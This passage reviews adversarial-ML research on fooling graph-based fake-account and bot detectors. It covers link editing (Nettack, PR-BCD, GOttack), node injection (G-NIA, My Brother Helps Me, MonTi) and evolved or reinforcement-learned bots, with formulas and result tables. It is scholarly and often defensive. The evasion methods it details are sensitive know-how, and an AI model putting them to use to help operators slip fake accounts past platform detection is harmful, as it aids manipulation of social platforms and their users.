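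Attacks on image classifiers avoid this kind of search by following the gradient, the slope of the objective with respect to each input. Pixel brightness can change slightly, so attackers can use the slope to choose which pixels to brighten. But a link in a graph either exists or does not, so the slope at zero can be a poor guide to the effect of adding a whole link.

The simple detector shows how poorly the gradient can predict the effect of adding a link. The gradient is computed by letting the new link's weight vary between 0 and 1, so that the link can count partly in the average. For the account with one neighbour, the gradient at weight 0 is −0.4, which predicts that one full link will lower the score from 0.75 to 0.35, well below the threshold. The true score is 0.55, so the account still counts as fake. For the account with twenty neighbours, the predicted score is 0.730 and the true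 score is 0.731. The gradient therefore misleads most for sparsely linked accounts, which are the easiest to attack. Zügner and colleagues compared the gradient with the actual change in the objective on a citation network and found that even the sign was sometimes wrong.

The effects of links also depend on one another. For the account with one neighbour, the first link to a real account lowers the score by 0.20 and the second by only 0.07. An attacker therefore cannot find the best set of five links by scoring each link once and taking the top five.

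### Nettack

Nettack (2018) was the first attack of this kind on graph neural networks, and researchers still compare newer attacks with it. It makes the problem manageable by simplifying the detector and choosing one change at a time.

The simplified detector is a surrogate model, a two-layer graph convolutional network without the nonlinear step between the layers. Its class scores are

$$\hat{A}^2 X W$$

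where $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix after linking every node to itself and rescaling by the number of links, and $W$ is a matrix that the attacker trains on the known labels. The target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ contains a weight for each node within two links of the target and zeros for all others. To find out what a new link would do, Nettack only has to update this row, and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry in a fixed number of operations.

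The attack then lists the changes to links and features that the rules allow, computes the exact value of the surrogate's objective after each one, and makes the best change. It repeats these steps on the altered graph until it has used up the budget. This greedy search can miss a pair of links that work well only together.

Two of the rules are meant to keep the attack unnoticeable. The distribution of the number of links per node must stay statistically close to the original, and a node may gain only features that tend to occur together with those it already has. The first rule does little to hide an attack on a social platform, because it applies to the whole graph, whose distribution barely changes when a single account suddenly follows forty strangers.

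Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on two citation networks and a network of political blogs, with 1,222 to 2,810 nodes each. Each attack could make as many changes as the target had links, plus two, and they retrained the victim model on the altered graph. On Cora, one of the citation networks, the share of targets that a graph convolutional network classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%. Adding random links to nodes of other classes left 61% correct. Influencer attacks, which altered five of the target's neighbours but not the target itself, left 67% correct. On the blog network, influencer attacks only lowered the share from 93% to 86%.

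The direct attacks succeeded almost every time partly because the budget was large enough to remove all of the target's links and add two new ones. The same budget would let the attacker flip every account in the worked example, however many neighbours it had. Even so, 5% of targets with a hundred or more links were still correctly classified after the attack, compared with 0.3% of those with one to five.

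An attacker who saw only the 10% of Cora closest to the target could still do significant damage with a direct attack, while an attacker using an influencer attack needed to see about 75% of the graph.

### Gradient attacks

Other attacks use the gradient despite its errors because one calculation gives the slope for every possible link at once, whereas Nettack has to score the candidates individually. The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA), which Chen and colleagues published in 2018, is an early example. Such an attack calculates the gradient of the target's loss with respect to each entry of the adjacency matrix. It then selects the entry with the steepest slope in a direction that the data allow, which means adding a missing link or removing an existing one. It flips that entry, recalculates the gradient on the new graph, and repeats until the budget runs out.

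Zügner and colleagues used a similar gradient attack as a baseline. On Cora it came close to Nettack, leaving 3% of the targets correctly classified, but on the blog network it left 41% correctly classified, compared with 6% for Nettack.

### PR-BCD: attacks on very large graphs

Gradient attacks in this simple form store a number for every possible link, so their memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* that the full adjacency matrix of a citation graph with 111 million papers would take 49 petabytes. Their attack, PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent), needed less than 11 gigabytes on that graph.

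PR-BCD replaces the yes-or-no choice for each link with a probability between 0 and 1 that the attack will flip it. It examines only a random block of possible links at a time:

1. Draw a block of possible links at random and set their probabilities to zero.
2. Run the detector on the graph with these links at fractional strength, and use the gradient to raise the probabilities of the harmful ones.
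3. Scale the probabilities back so that the expected number of flipped links stays within the budget.
4. Keep the promising links, replace the rest of the block with new random ones, and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, stop drawing new links and fine-tune the probabilities of those that remain.
6. Draw several complete sets of links according to the probabilities, and keep the set that does the most damage.

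The last step converts the solution back to whole links, which may make the attack less damaging. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvA* that relaxing the problem this way produces solutions far from the optimum. Their attack searches the discrete problem directly with an evolutionary algorithm, so it needs no gradient.

PR-BCD is a white-box attack, since it needs the gradient of the model it targets. Geisler and colleagues justify this by arguing that a defender wants to know the worst case. On the graph with 111 million papers, the attack succeeded on about 90% of targets when it could change a quarter as many links as the target had. The success rate dropped to 30% when the model gave less weight to neighbours far from the neighbourhood's median. Undefended models were more fragile on the large graphs than on the small ones.

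Geisler and colleagues also studied attackers who share one budget among many targets, much as an operator with a thousand fake accounts would. The usual objective, cross-entropy, grows fastest for nodes that the model already misclassifies, so the attack wastes links on accounts that have already escaped. Their alternative for two classes amounts to

$$\tanh(z_{\text{real}} - z_{\text{fake}})$$

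where $z_{\text{real}}$ and $z_{\text{fake}}$ are the detector's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. This curve is steep near zero and flat elsewhere, which directs the budget to accounts close to the boundary. A related objective that simply ignores misclassified nodes made a greedy attack on a citation network twice as damaging to accuracy as cross-entropy did.

### GOttack: a reusable pattern

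Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025) found in *GOttack* that successful attacks often choose similar nodes. GOttack describes a node by the positions, called orbits, that it occupies in small connected patterns of up to five nodes. The attack counts how often each node occupies each of the 73 orbits and labels the node with its two most frequent ones. The nodes that successful attacks often choose are labelled with orbits 15 and 18, both of which are end points three or four links away from another end point of the pattern. These nodes tend to lie on the outskirts of the graph. In graphs where linked nodes are usually of the same kind, a node far from the target is more likely to be of a different kind.

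Alom and colleagues found that 77% of Nettack's first choices on Cora had this label, compared with 24% of all nodes. On the blog network the figures were 97.5% and 9.4%. GOttack therefore considers only nodes with this label. The attacker finds these nodes once per graph and can reuse them for every target. GOttack scores them with the same surrogate model as Nettack and picks the best.

The pattern is weaker on PubMed, another citation network, where 25% of Nettack's first choices had the label, compared with 20% of all nodes. On BlogCatalog, a social network of bloggers in which only 40% of links join nodes of the same class, the share was 2.5%, slightly below the 3.25% that random choice would give. TwiBot-20's homophily ratio of 0.53 is closer to BlogCatalog's than to Cora's, so the shortcut may be of little use on bot data.

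Alom and colleagues compared six attacks, each able to change a single link, on three types of graph neural network and five datasets, which gives fifteen results per attack. The table shows the mean and median share of targets that the models misclassified. SGA is a gradient attack that searches only a small part of the graph around the target.

| Attack | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random link | 13.2% | 14.0% |
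| PR-BCD | 34.8% | 36.1% |
| FGA | 38.1% | 40.1% |
| Nettack | 44.8% | 47.0% |
| GOttack | 45.9% | 52.1% |
| SGA | 46.3% | 47.0% |

Alom and colleagues report an overall rate of 52.08% for GOttack, which is a median. By the mean, SGA is slightly ahead of GOttack, and GOttack leads Nettack by only about one point. GOttack averaged 58% over budgets of one to five links, while PR-BCD and SGA each averaged 57%. GOttack has a clearer advantage over Nettack in speed on dense graphs, taking 512 seconds on BlogCatalog compared with Nettack's 917.

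PR-BCD's poor result seems to contradict Geisler and colleagues, who found it slightly stronger than Nettack. The results probably differ because Geisler and colleagues let PR-BCD attack the victim model directly, whereas Alom and colleagues ran it on a surrogate and then tested the links on other models. Because the rankings depend so much on the set-up, the attacks need to be compared in a common test. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) has since re-evaluated several of them, including Nettack, FGA and GOttack. None of the experiments above show how well the attacks would work against bot detectors if the attacks had to respect the limits on who follows whom.

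### Attacks on detectors that spread suspicion

Two older attacks were designed for fake account detection, and they target detectors that spread scores along links rather than neural networks. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (Wang and Gong, 2019) attacks a detector called LinLBP. Apart from notation, LinLBP uses the SybilSCAR rule with 0.5 subtracted from every score, so a negative final score means the account is classified as real.

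Wang and Gong turned the optimisation problem round. Instead of fixing a budget and maximising the damage, they required that the detector miss every target and minimised the cost:

$$\min_B \sum_{u<v} B_{uv} C_{uv} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{all targets missed}, \quad \sum_v B_{uv} \le K$$

$B_{uv}$ is 1 if the attacker changes the link between $u$ and $v$, $C_{uv}$ is the price of that change, and $K$ is the most changes any one account may undergo. To solve this problem approximately, the attack lets $B_{uv}$ take fractional values, considers only links that involve a target, and replaces the requirement on the targets with a penalty on their scores. It alternates between running one round of the detector's score-spreading and updating the links, and each time it converts the largest fractions into whole link changes.

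The costs let Wang and Gong roughly represent whether an account would consent to a link. In one scenario, a link between two fake accounts costs 1, a link to a real account the attacker has hijacked costs 10, and a link to any other real user costs 100. They assumed the attacker had hijacked 100 real accounts.

They tested the attack on a Twitter graph with 21.3 million accounts, using 100 random targets and at most 20 changes per target. When all links cost the same, the detector missed 85% of the targets, all of which it had caught before. Random changes hid only 2%. With the three price levels, the detector missed 82%, and the attack made 1,855 changes at a total cost of 26,550. At most 249 of those changes, or about 2.5 per target, can have involved real users who had not been hijacked. The attack needed few changes involving these users, but it depended on having hijacked accounts to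 link to.

On a small Facebook graph where users had 44 friends on average, the attack was less effective. The detector missed 78% of random targets at equal prices and 60% at the three price levels. Wang and Gong attribute this to the graph's density, which is consistent with the worked example.

On a network of product reviewers, an attacker who knew 20% of the real users did nearly as well as one who knew the complete graph. The attack also worked on other detectors, but an attacker who guesses the wrong kind of detector loses much of the benefit. On Facebook, the links that fooled LinLBP for 94% of a connected group of targets fooled a graph convolutional network for 54%. Nettack's links fooled the graph convolutional network for 64% but LinLBP for only 22%.

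The attack also raised the share of real users whom the detector wrongly flagged on the Facebook graph from 1% to about 10%, which a platform might notice. The fakes in the Facebook experiments were unrealistic because Wang and Gong made them by copying the network of real users. Before the attack, the targets had average clustering coefficients of about 0.5 or more, compared with 0.0006 for the Sybils on Renren.

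Xu, Du and Zeng (2020), in *Attacking Graph-Based Classification without Changing Existing Connections*, designed an attack on LinLBP that adds new fake accounts without changing any existing links. Each new account links both to the fakes it is meant to protect and to other accounts, most of them real. The links to real users give the new account a negative score, which it passes on to those fakes.

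The attack's success depends on how each new account's links are divided between the targets and real accounts. A new account with few links to the targets hardly affects them. One with too many has too few real neighbours to look real itself, so it doesn't protect the targets. On a graph of email addresses from the company Enron, a roughly even split worked best. With 90 new accounts and 40 links each, the detector missed all the new accounts and all 100 targets. On the denser Facebook graph, it missed at most about half of the targets.

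Adding more accounts did not always help the attack. To avoid suspicion, Xu and colleagues allowed each existing account to receive at most 20 links from new ones. Once the most useful real users had reached this limit, later accounts had to link to less useful ones, and with some settings the share of targets the detector missed fell to zero.

Xu and colleagues assume that real users who want larger networks will readily accept requests to connect. The Enron result needs about 1,800 links to non-target accounts, which would take roughly 6,900 requests at Renren's acceptance rate.

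### An attacker who reaches only part of the graph

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, limited which accounts the attacker can change, reasoning that an operator may have a few bots but cannot alter a celebrity's account. Their attacker may change only 1% of the nodes and none of the best-connected 10% (30% in a stricter version). The attacker sees the graph but not the model's parameters or predictions, and tries to lower the model's overall accuracy rather than hide a particular account.

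The question is then which nodes to alter. Ma and colleagues showed that, under simplifying assumptions, a node's influence on a graph convolutional network is proportional to how often random walks through the graph end at that node. Their importance score for node $i$ is

$$I_i = \sum_j [M^L]_{ji}$$

where $[M^L]_{ji}$ is the probability that a walk of $L$ steps from $j$ ends at $i$. At each step, the walk stays put or moves to a neighbour, with equal probability for each option. For one step on a graph with a centre and four nodes linked only to it, the centre scores 2.2 and each outer node 0.7. The attacker can compute this from the graph alone.

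Choosing the nodes with the highest scores raised the model's loss but increased its error rate only slightly, because the chosen nodes often influenced the same neighbours. To correct for this, after choosing each node, Ma and colleagues' attack excludes that node's immediate neighbours and disregards the nodes that the chosen node already influences strongly.

In tests on three citation networks, the attacker could not alter the best-connected 10% of nodes. On Cora, the corrected attack lowered the accuracy of a two-layer graph convolutional network from 85.6% to 78.5%. Altering the permitted nodes with the most links worked about as well (78.2%). The corrected attack lowered a seven-layer network's accuracy from 86.2% to 52.7%, while altering random nodes lowered it only to 68.8%. A deeper network takes in information from farther away, which may be why a few altered nodes did much more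 harm to the seven-layer network.

The attack changes nodes' features, not their links. It relies on more information about the model than its rules suggest, because Ma and colleagues used the model's own gradients to decide which features to change and in which direction. They argue that an attacker would know this from experience. An operator of fake accounts probably knows what a real profile looks like, but the 1% of nodes altered in these tests could lie almost anywhere in the graph. To reach comparable positions on a social platform, the operator would have to hijack ordinary users' accounts or place fake accounts among them.

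## How can one added account hide another?

An operator who cannot alter other people's accounts can still register new ones. Node injection attacks use the links of these new accounts to change how a detector classifies a target account.

*My Brother Helps Me* (2023) was the first study to try node injection on bot detectors that use graph neural networks. Its attack adds one account with one link, and it fully succeeds only if the detector classifies both the target and the added account as human. Mukherjee and colleagues later used node injection alongside edge editing in BOCLOAK.

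### Why one new neighbour can be enough

In the worked example from the previous section, adding a single real-looking neighbour never hides a fake account. To hide the account, the mean score of its neighbours has to fall below 0.4, so if it has $d$ fake neighbours that score 0.9 each, the added neighbour must score less than $0.4 - 0.5d$. That limit is −0.1 for an account with one fake neighbour and −9.6 for an account with twenty, both below the 0.1 that real accounts score.

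One added account can hide another from a graph neural network because a neighbour passes on a whole vector of features, and an attacker can push many of them to unusual values at once. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack called G-NIA, which trains one network to generate the new node's features and another to choose its link. Each feature must stay between the lowest and highest values in the data, but the attack can combine values freely. On a graph of Reddit posts, one added node with one link made a graph convolutional network misclassify 99.9% of targets, up from 8% before the attack. Nearly all of this effect came from the generated features. When the new node instead copied a random node from the class that the model was most likely to confuse with the target's, three models misclassified only 10% to 14% of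 targets.

The test favoured the attacker in two ways. The Reddit nodes had only 3.7 links on average, and nodes with few links are the easiest to flip. The features were also continuous numbers. On the citation network Citeseer, where each feature records whether a paper contains a certain word, G-NIA did much worse against models it had not trained on. One of them misclassified 36% of targets, up from 21% with no attack. Social media profiles have both kinds of feature, because they include counts and yes-or-no properties.

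### From a generated vector to a profile

*My Brother Helps Me* adapts G-NIA in four steps. The attacker first trains a surrogate model on labelled accounts. This model encodes an account's description, tweets, counts and yes-or-no properties separately, and each fills a quarter of the account's embedding, the vector that represents it. One layer of message passing then combines this embedding with those of the account's neighbours, using the same rule as BotRGCN. The attacker never queries the victim detector.

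In the second step, another network generates the newcomer's embedding. Its inputs are the target's embedding, the average embedding of the target's neighbours, and the weights that the surrogate uses to separate bots from humans. A third network then chooses whom the newcomer follows, either the target or one of the target's neighbours. The two networks train together to minimise

$$L = \sum_t \left(P'_{t,\text{bot}} - P'_{t,\text{human}}\right)$$

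where $P'_{t,\text{bot}}$ and $P'_{t,\text{human}}$ are the probabilities that the surrogate assigns to target $t$ after the newcomer has joined. A target that the surrogate considers 80% likely to be a bot adds 0.6 to the sum, and one that it considers 80% likely to be human subtracts 0.6. The newcomer's own classification does not enter the objective, even though the attack also requires the newcomer to pass as human.

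An embedding is not yet an account, because nobody can type one into a registration form. The fourth step, attribute recovery, works back from the embedding to a profile. For the counts, the researchers train a recovery network $M$ on existing accounts to minimise

$$L_{\text{counts}} = \sum_j \left( \sum_i \left|M(x_j)_i - n_{ji}\right| + 0.01 \left\|E(M(x_j)) - x_j\right\|_1 \right)$$

where $n_{ji}$ is count $i$ of account $j$, rescaled to a common range, $x_j$ is the part of the embedding that encodes the counts, and $E$ is the surrogate's encoder. The first term penalises wrong counts. The second penalises counts that would not produce the same embedding if the surrogate encoded them again. A similar network recovers three yes-or-no properties: whether the account is protected, whether it is verified, and whether it has the default profile picture.

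The researchers set the newcomer's description and tweet vectors to zero instead of trying to recover text from the generated embedding. This discards the two quarters of the embedding that encode text, so the newcomer has no biography and no posts.

### Limits on the new account

The researchers limited the added account's counts so that an operator could create it cheaply. It has no followers, so the operator doesn't have to buy any, and it is at most 100 days old. The table compares these limits with the average account in the two test datasets, Cresci-2015 (1,950 humans and 3,351 bots) and TwiBot-22.

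| Count | Limit for the new account | Mean, Cresci-2015 | Mean, TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 0 | 246 | 41,230 |
| Active days | 100 | 3,201 | 2,128 |
| Characters in screen name | 15 | 11 | 14 |
| Accounts followed | 5,000 | 386 | 2,251 |
| Statuses | 500 (Cresci-2015), 40,000 (TwiBot-22) | 3 | 21,689 |

An account at these limits is unremarkable on TwiBot-22, where the counts vary so much that each limit lies within about 1.3 standard deviations of the mean. It is an extreme outlier on Cresci-2015, where an age of 100 days is 6.7 standard deviations below the mean, 5,000 followed accounts is 8 above, and 500 statuses is 20 above. The added account on Cresci-2015 can therefore have the kind of exaggerated features that the worked example requires.

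Each count is possible on its own, but the combination is odd. The paper defines the status count as the number of public lists that include the account, although an average of 21,689 fits posts better. At the TwiBot-22 limits, the account has published 400 posts a day but has no text if statuses are posts, or is on 40,000 people's lists but has no followers if they are lists. Its profile may also show up to 5,000 followed accounts while the graph contains only one link. Public datasets omit many links, so a detector trained on them may learn to ignore this mismatch, but a platform has the complete graph.

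The published limits do not cover yes-or-no properties, which BotRGCN relies on more than any other kind of evidence. For example, the method as described does not prevent the recovery network from giving the added account a verified badge.

### Results on four detectors

The researchers attacked four detectors from the TwiBot-22 benchmark: a plain graph convolutional network (GCN), BotRGCN, HGT and Simple-HGN. The last two use attention and treat each type of link differently. The full TwiBot-22 graph did not fit in their graphics card's memory, so they ran the tests on five subgraphs of about 50,000 accounts each, roughly 9% of them bots. The table shows means and standard deviations over repeated runs, in per cent.

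| Victim detector | Cresci-2015: target classified as human | Cresci-2015: newcomer detected | TwiBot-22: target classified as human | TwiBot-22: newcomer detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 95.7 ± 1.4 | 0.0 | 94.0 ± 5.4 | 2.7 ± 5.1 |
| HGT | 94.8 ± 1.2 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 89.4 ± 3.6 | 5.4 ± 10.8 |
| Simple-HGN | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 0.0 | 74.9 ± 2.2 | 7.4 ± 14.8 |
| BotRGCN | 95.7 ± 1.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 73.7 ± 1.7 | 12.9 ± 19.2 |

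The researchers attribute the weaker results on TwiBot-22 to more complex networks and better-disguised bots. The outlying counts on Cresci-2015 may be another reason, but they did not test this.

The standard deviations in the last column are larger than the means. For HGT and Simple-HGN, the standard deviation is exactly twice the mean, which is possible for five non-negative results only if four of them are zero. So both detectors caught no newcomers in four runs, and in the remaining run HGT caught 27% and Simple-HGN caught 37%. The attack usually hides the newcomers completely but occasionally fails on a large share of them, possibly because the training objective does not include the newcomer.

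On TwiBot-22, the attack worked least well against BotRGCN, even though BotRGCN is the victim model most similar to the surrogate. The GCN may be more vulnerable because of how it weights neighbours. In a standard GCN, a neighbour's weight is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is its number of links, so an added account with one link has about seven times the weight of a neighbour with 99 links.

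### Which parts of the attack matter

The researchers replaced parts of the attack one at a time and repeated the TwiBot-22 tests. Choosing the link at random from the target and its neighbours worked about as well as choosing it with the trained network. Success fell by less than one percentage point on the GCN and by three points on HGT, and rose slightly on the other two detectors. They suggest that the subgraphs contained too few of each target's neighbours to leave much choice.

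In another test, the newcomer received a copy of the target's embedding instead of a generated one. The GCN classified 86% of the targets as human, down from 94% in the full attack, and HGT classified 84% as human, down from 89%. The other two detectors classified about as many as human as before. But the detectors caught 27% to 39% of the newcomers, up from 3% to 13%, so the generated embedding helps the newcomer avoid detection more than it helps the target.

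The type of surrogate had a similar effect. When the researchers used a plain GCN, which ignores the direction of links, as the surrogate, the detectors caught 67% to 80% of the newcomers on TwiBot-22. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) warns more generally that attacks built on surrogates may transfer poorly, because the surrogate and the victim model separate the classes differently. Its own method learns by trial and error without a surrogate, but on a social platform that would require feedback that fake account operators rarely get.

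An attack trained on one TwiBot-22 subgraph hid targets on the others to within about one percentage point of its original success rate. It hid the added accounts less well on those subgraphs, where the detectors caught 8% to 17% of them, compared with 3% to 13% on the subgraph used for training.

### How many bots had the detectors already missed?

Strangely, the ablated attacks did slightly better than the full attack. BotRGCN classified 73.7% of the targets as human under the full attack, 74.9% when the added account copied the target, 74.4% with a random link and 74.6% with the weaker surrogate. An added account that copies a bot brings hardly any human traits to it, so many of the targets may have passed as human before the attack began.

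*My Brother Helps Me* counts an attack as successful if the detector classifies the target as human afterwards. The paper does not restrict the count to bots caught before the attack, so successes may include bots that the detector had already missed. It also reports no result without an attack.

On Cresci-2015 this hardly matters, since the *TwiBot-22* benchmark shows all four detectors catching about 99% of the bots there. On TwiBot-22 itself it matters a great deal, because the same detectors miss more than half of the bots when nobody attacks them. If $m$ is the share of bots that a detector misses without an attack and $s$ is the share that it classifies as human after one, the attack has hidden

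$$\frac{s - m}{1 - m}$$

of the bots that the detector had caught, assuming that no bot it had missed becomes detectable.

| Victim detector | Bots missed without an attack ($m$) | Targets classified as human after the attack ($s$) | Implied share of caught bots that the attack hid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 55% | 94% | 87% |
| HGT | 72% | 89% | 62% |
| Simple-HGN | 67% | 75% | 24% |
| BotRGCN | 53% | 74% | 44% |

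The last column is only a rough guide. The benchmark figures come from the full TwiBot-22 dataset, in which 14% of accounts are bots, whereas the attack ran on subgraphs with 9% bots. The targets may also have included bots from the detectors' training data, which a detector recognises more easily. But the results for the newcomers that copied their targets support the same conclusion. The detectors caught 27% to 39% of them, close to the 28% to 47% of ordinary bots they catch on the full dataset.

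If the paper did count all bots, its TwiBot-22 figures overstate the attack, slightly for the GCN and greatly for Simple-HGN. Simple-HGN and BotRGCN look equally robust in the published results, but by this estimate the attack hid nearly twice as large a share of the bots BotRGCN had caught as of those Simple-HGN had caught. Comparing every attack with a no-attack baseline would settle the question.

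### Hiding a whole gang

An operator rarely has just one account to hide. Yang and colleagues point out that the two most recent attacks before their RoBCTRL targeted isolated users. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025) presents MonTi, an attack that injects several nodes at once to protect a group of targets. MonTi's attacker has the graph, some of the labels and a surrogate model, but no access to the victim detector.

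Earlier methods typically add nodes one after another and give each the same number of links. MonTi generates all of them together:

1. It collects the nodes within two links of the gang and, if there are more than 128, keeps the 128 that a trained scoring function ranks highest. These are the candidates for links.
2. It feeds the targets, the candidates and the new nodes, which start as random vectors, into a transformer, whose attention lets each node's vector depend on all the others.
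3. It converts the new nodes' vectors into features, within the range of values in the data.
4. It scores every possible link from a new node by the similarity of the two nodes' vectors. Each new node gets one link to a target, and the remaining links in the edge budget go to the highest-scoring pairs, including pairs of new nodes.

Some new nodes can therefore end up with many links and others with one. The training objective is

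$$\frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \max\left(s'_{t,\text{fraud}} - s'_{t,\text{benign}},\; 0\right)$$

where $T$ is the gang and the $s'$ are the surrogate's scores after the attack. A target that already looks benign contributes zero, so the attack doesn't waste effort on it.

Choi and colleagues tested MonTi on three graphs, none of which has accounts as nodes. In GossipCop-S, the nodes are news articles, linked if several of the same users tweeted both, and a gang is a set of fake articles that one user tweeted. In YelpChi, the nodes are reviews, and a gang is a set of fake reviews by one user or of one product in one month. In LifeIns, the nodes are medical insurance claims, which experts at the insurance company grouped into gangs.

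The attacks targeted three detectors built to find fraudsters who hide among honest users. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN filter out neighbours that look too different from the account being classified. GAGA groups neighbours by their known labels and pools each group separately, so the new nodes, which have no label, are pooled with the unlabelled neighbours. The surrogate was a plain GCN. The table shows the share of fraudulent targets that each detector misclassified, and the last column applies the formula from the previous table.

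| Dataset | Detector | No attack | G-NIA | MonTi | Share of caught targets that MonTi hid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | CARE-GNN | 48.0% | 60.7% | 88.4% | 78% |
| GossipCop-S | PC-GNN | 55.6% | 66.3% | 89.4% | 76% |
| GossipCop-S | GAGA | 21.7% | 25.8% | 41.3% | 25% |
| YelpChi | CARE-GNN | 29.8% | 34.8% | 55.6% | 37% |
| YelpChi | PC-GNN | 59.1% | 63.6% | 94.2% | 86% |
| YelpChi | GAGA | 28.0% | 28.8% | 29.6% | 2% |
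| LifeIns | CARE-GNN | 16.4% | 15.9% | 18.6% | 3% |
| LifeIns | PC-GNN | 16.2% | 16.3% | 19.8% | 4% |
| LifeIns | GAGA | 15.7% | 17.1% | 27.3% | 14% |

Choi and colleagues extended G-NIA to add several nodes for this comparison. They also compared MonTi with three other injection attacks, TDGIA, Cluster Attack and G²A2C. MonTi beat every other attack in 25 of 27 comparisons, including those where the surrogate and victim were the same type. One exception is PC-GNN on LifeIns, where G²A2C reached 20.1%. MonTi was also faster than G-NIA, taking 1,700 seconds on GossipCop-S, including training, compared with 14,880.

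MonTi's large effects are on GossipCop-S and YelpChi, where features are continuous. It achieved little against CARE-GNN and PC-GNN on LifeIns, which has binary features, like Citeseer in the G-NIA tests.

As in *My Brother Helps Me*, the choice of links mattered less than one might expect. With random links, CARE-GNN still misclassified 80% of the GossipCop-S targets, compared with 89% under the full attack in the same test. With features copied from random existing nodes, it misclassified 78%. The features were essential against GAGA, which misclassified 26% of targets when they were copied, barely more than the 22% it misclassified without an attack.

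MonTi also needs far more new nodes than the single-account attack. On GossipCop-S it added an average of 52 nodes and 2,356 links to protect a gang of about 12. On YelpChi it added 25 nodes for gangs of about 5, and on LifeIns 19 for gangs of about 6.

Choi and colleagues found that larger gangs benefit more from the attack and concluded that they are a greater threat. But on GossipCop-S, the number of added nodes was 5% of the number of nodes in and directly around the gang, up to a cap. MonTi could add only one node when there were at most 10 such nodes, but added at least 50 when there were more than 1,000. CARE-GNN's misclassification rate rose from 48% to 59% for the smallest gangs and from 55% to 99% for the largest, and this difference may come from the number of added nodes as much as from the gang's size.

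The smallest gangs are also the closest match to the one-account attack on bots. By the same formula, one added node hid 20% of the targets that CARE-GNN had caught, 16% of those PC-GNN had caught and 14% of those GAGA had caught. These figures are well below the headline results of both papers.

Links in these graphs also follow from behaviour, so an attacker can't place them one at a time. A new Yelp review is automatically linked to every review that gives the same product the same star rating, whether or not that helps the gang. MonTi instead chooses each link freely. Choi and colleagues found that the attack left the classification of other nodes almost unchanged, but they did not report how many of the added nodes the detectors flagged as fraudulent.

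## How are groups of fake accounts trained to mislead a detector?

MonTi and the single-account attack both train by following the gradient of a surrogate model. Reinforcement learning needs less information, only the detector's classification of each account. A program called an agent tries an action, receives a number that grades the outcome (the reward), and gradually learns to choose actions that led to high rewards.

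This suits attacks on fake account detectors because links either exist or don't, which makes gradients unreliable, and operators never see the detector's parameters. An operator also tends to run many accounts, so an attack requires planning a sequence of moves by several accounts instead of finding one best link.

### State, action and reward

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the usual formulation in an attack called RL-S2V. The state is the current graph with the target account marked, and each action adds or removes one link. The attempt ends after a fixed number of actions, when the agent receives a reward of 1 if the detector misclassifies the target and −1 otherwise. Earlier actions receive no reward.

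The agent learns to estimate $Q^*(s, a)$, the total reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses the best actions from then on:

$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \max_{a'} Q^*(s_{t+1}, a')$$

Suppose the simple detector from the earlier worked example is scoring a fake account with one fake neighbour, and the account's operator may add two links. Linking to a real user lowers the account's score from 0.75 to 0.55, which still counts as fake, so the agent earns no reward. A second such link lowers the score to 0.483 and earns a reward of 1. The first link also has a value of 1, because it leads to a state from which the agent can win. If the first link goes to another fake account instead, it has a value of −1, because no single link can then hide the target. The agent can therefore learn to make moves that earn no immediate reward.

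In a real network the agent can't list every state, so a graph neural network estimates the values. Dai and colleagues also split each action in two, with the agent picking one end of the link and then the other. With 10,000 accounts, it scores about 20,000 options instead of almost 50 million.

In tests on the citation network Cora, the agent could delete one link near each target. This lowered the accuracy of a GCN from 81.0% to 71.2%, close to the 70.7% reached by trying every possible deletion. The agent could check the GCN's labels on these targets. On new targets, without any feedback, it lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, just over half the drop from exhaustive search, which lowered it to 70.8%.

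The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) describes a later attack, NIPA, that used the same learning method to add new nodes. Its designers considered this more realistic than changing existing links. The attack worked better on sparser networks.

### Evolved spambots

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for evasive bots that imitates evolution. The researchers wrote each account's history as a string with one letter for each tweet, reply or retweet. Spambots run by the same software tend to share long identical stretches, and a detector by some of the same researchers looks for those stretches.

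The GenBot algorithm starts with 30 identical groups of bots, with each bot represented as a string of 2,000 letters. It changes letters at random, swaps stretches between bots and swaps bots between groups. It keeps a change only if it makes the shared stretches in a group more like those in a group of 3,474 real accounts. After 20,000 generations, the evolved bots matched the real accounts' overall similarity to within 3%. The detector's F1 was 0.923 on ordinary spambots and 0.298 on the evolved ones. A second detector, based on the content of posts, did badly on both but slightly better on the evolved bots (0.480 against 0.435).

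GenBot scored groups, so nothing stopped individual bots from behaving oddly. The evolved bots mixed tweets, replies and retweets almost evenly, which shows up in the normalised entropy of each account's actions:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 3} \sum_{b} p_b \ln p_b$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of actions of type $b$. An even mix of actions gives 1, and an account with 65% tweets, 20% replies and 15% retweets gives 0.81. The evolved bots averaged about 1 and the real accounts 0.8. Cresci and colleagues propose adding this kind of check to detectors.

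### Agents that divide the work

Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee (2021), in *Socialbots on Fire*, trained a bot to gain influence without being removed by a detector. One agent chooses the next activity: tweet, retweet, reply or mention. When the activity involves another user, a second agent chooses whom to approach. The reward depends on how many people a message from the bot would reach through its followers, and it increases the longer the bot survives. A random forest checks the bot after every 20 activities and removes it if it looks automated. This detector had an F1 of nearly 90% on unseen Twitter accounts.

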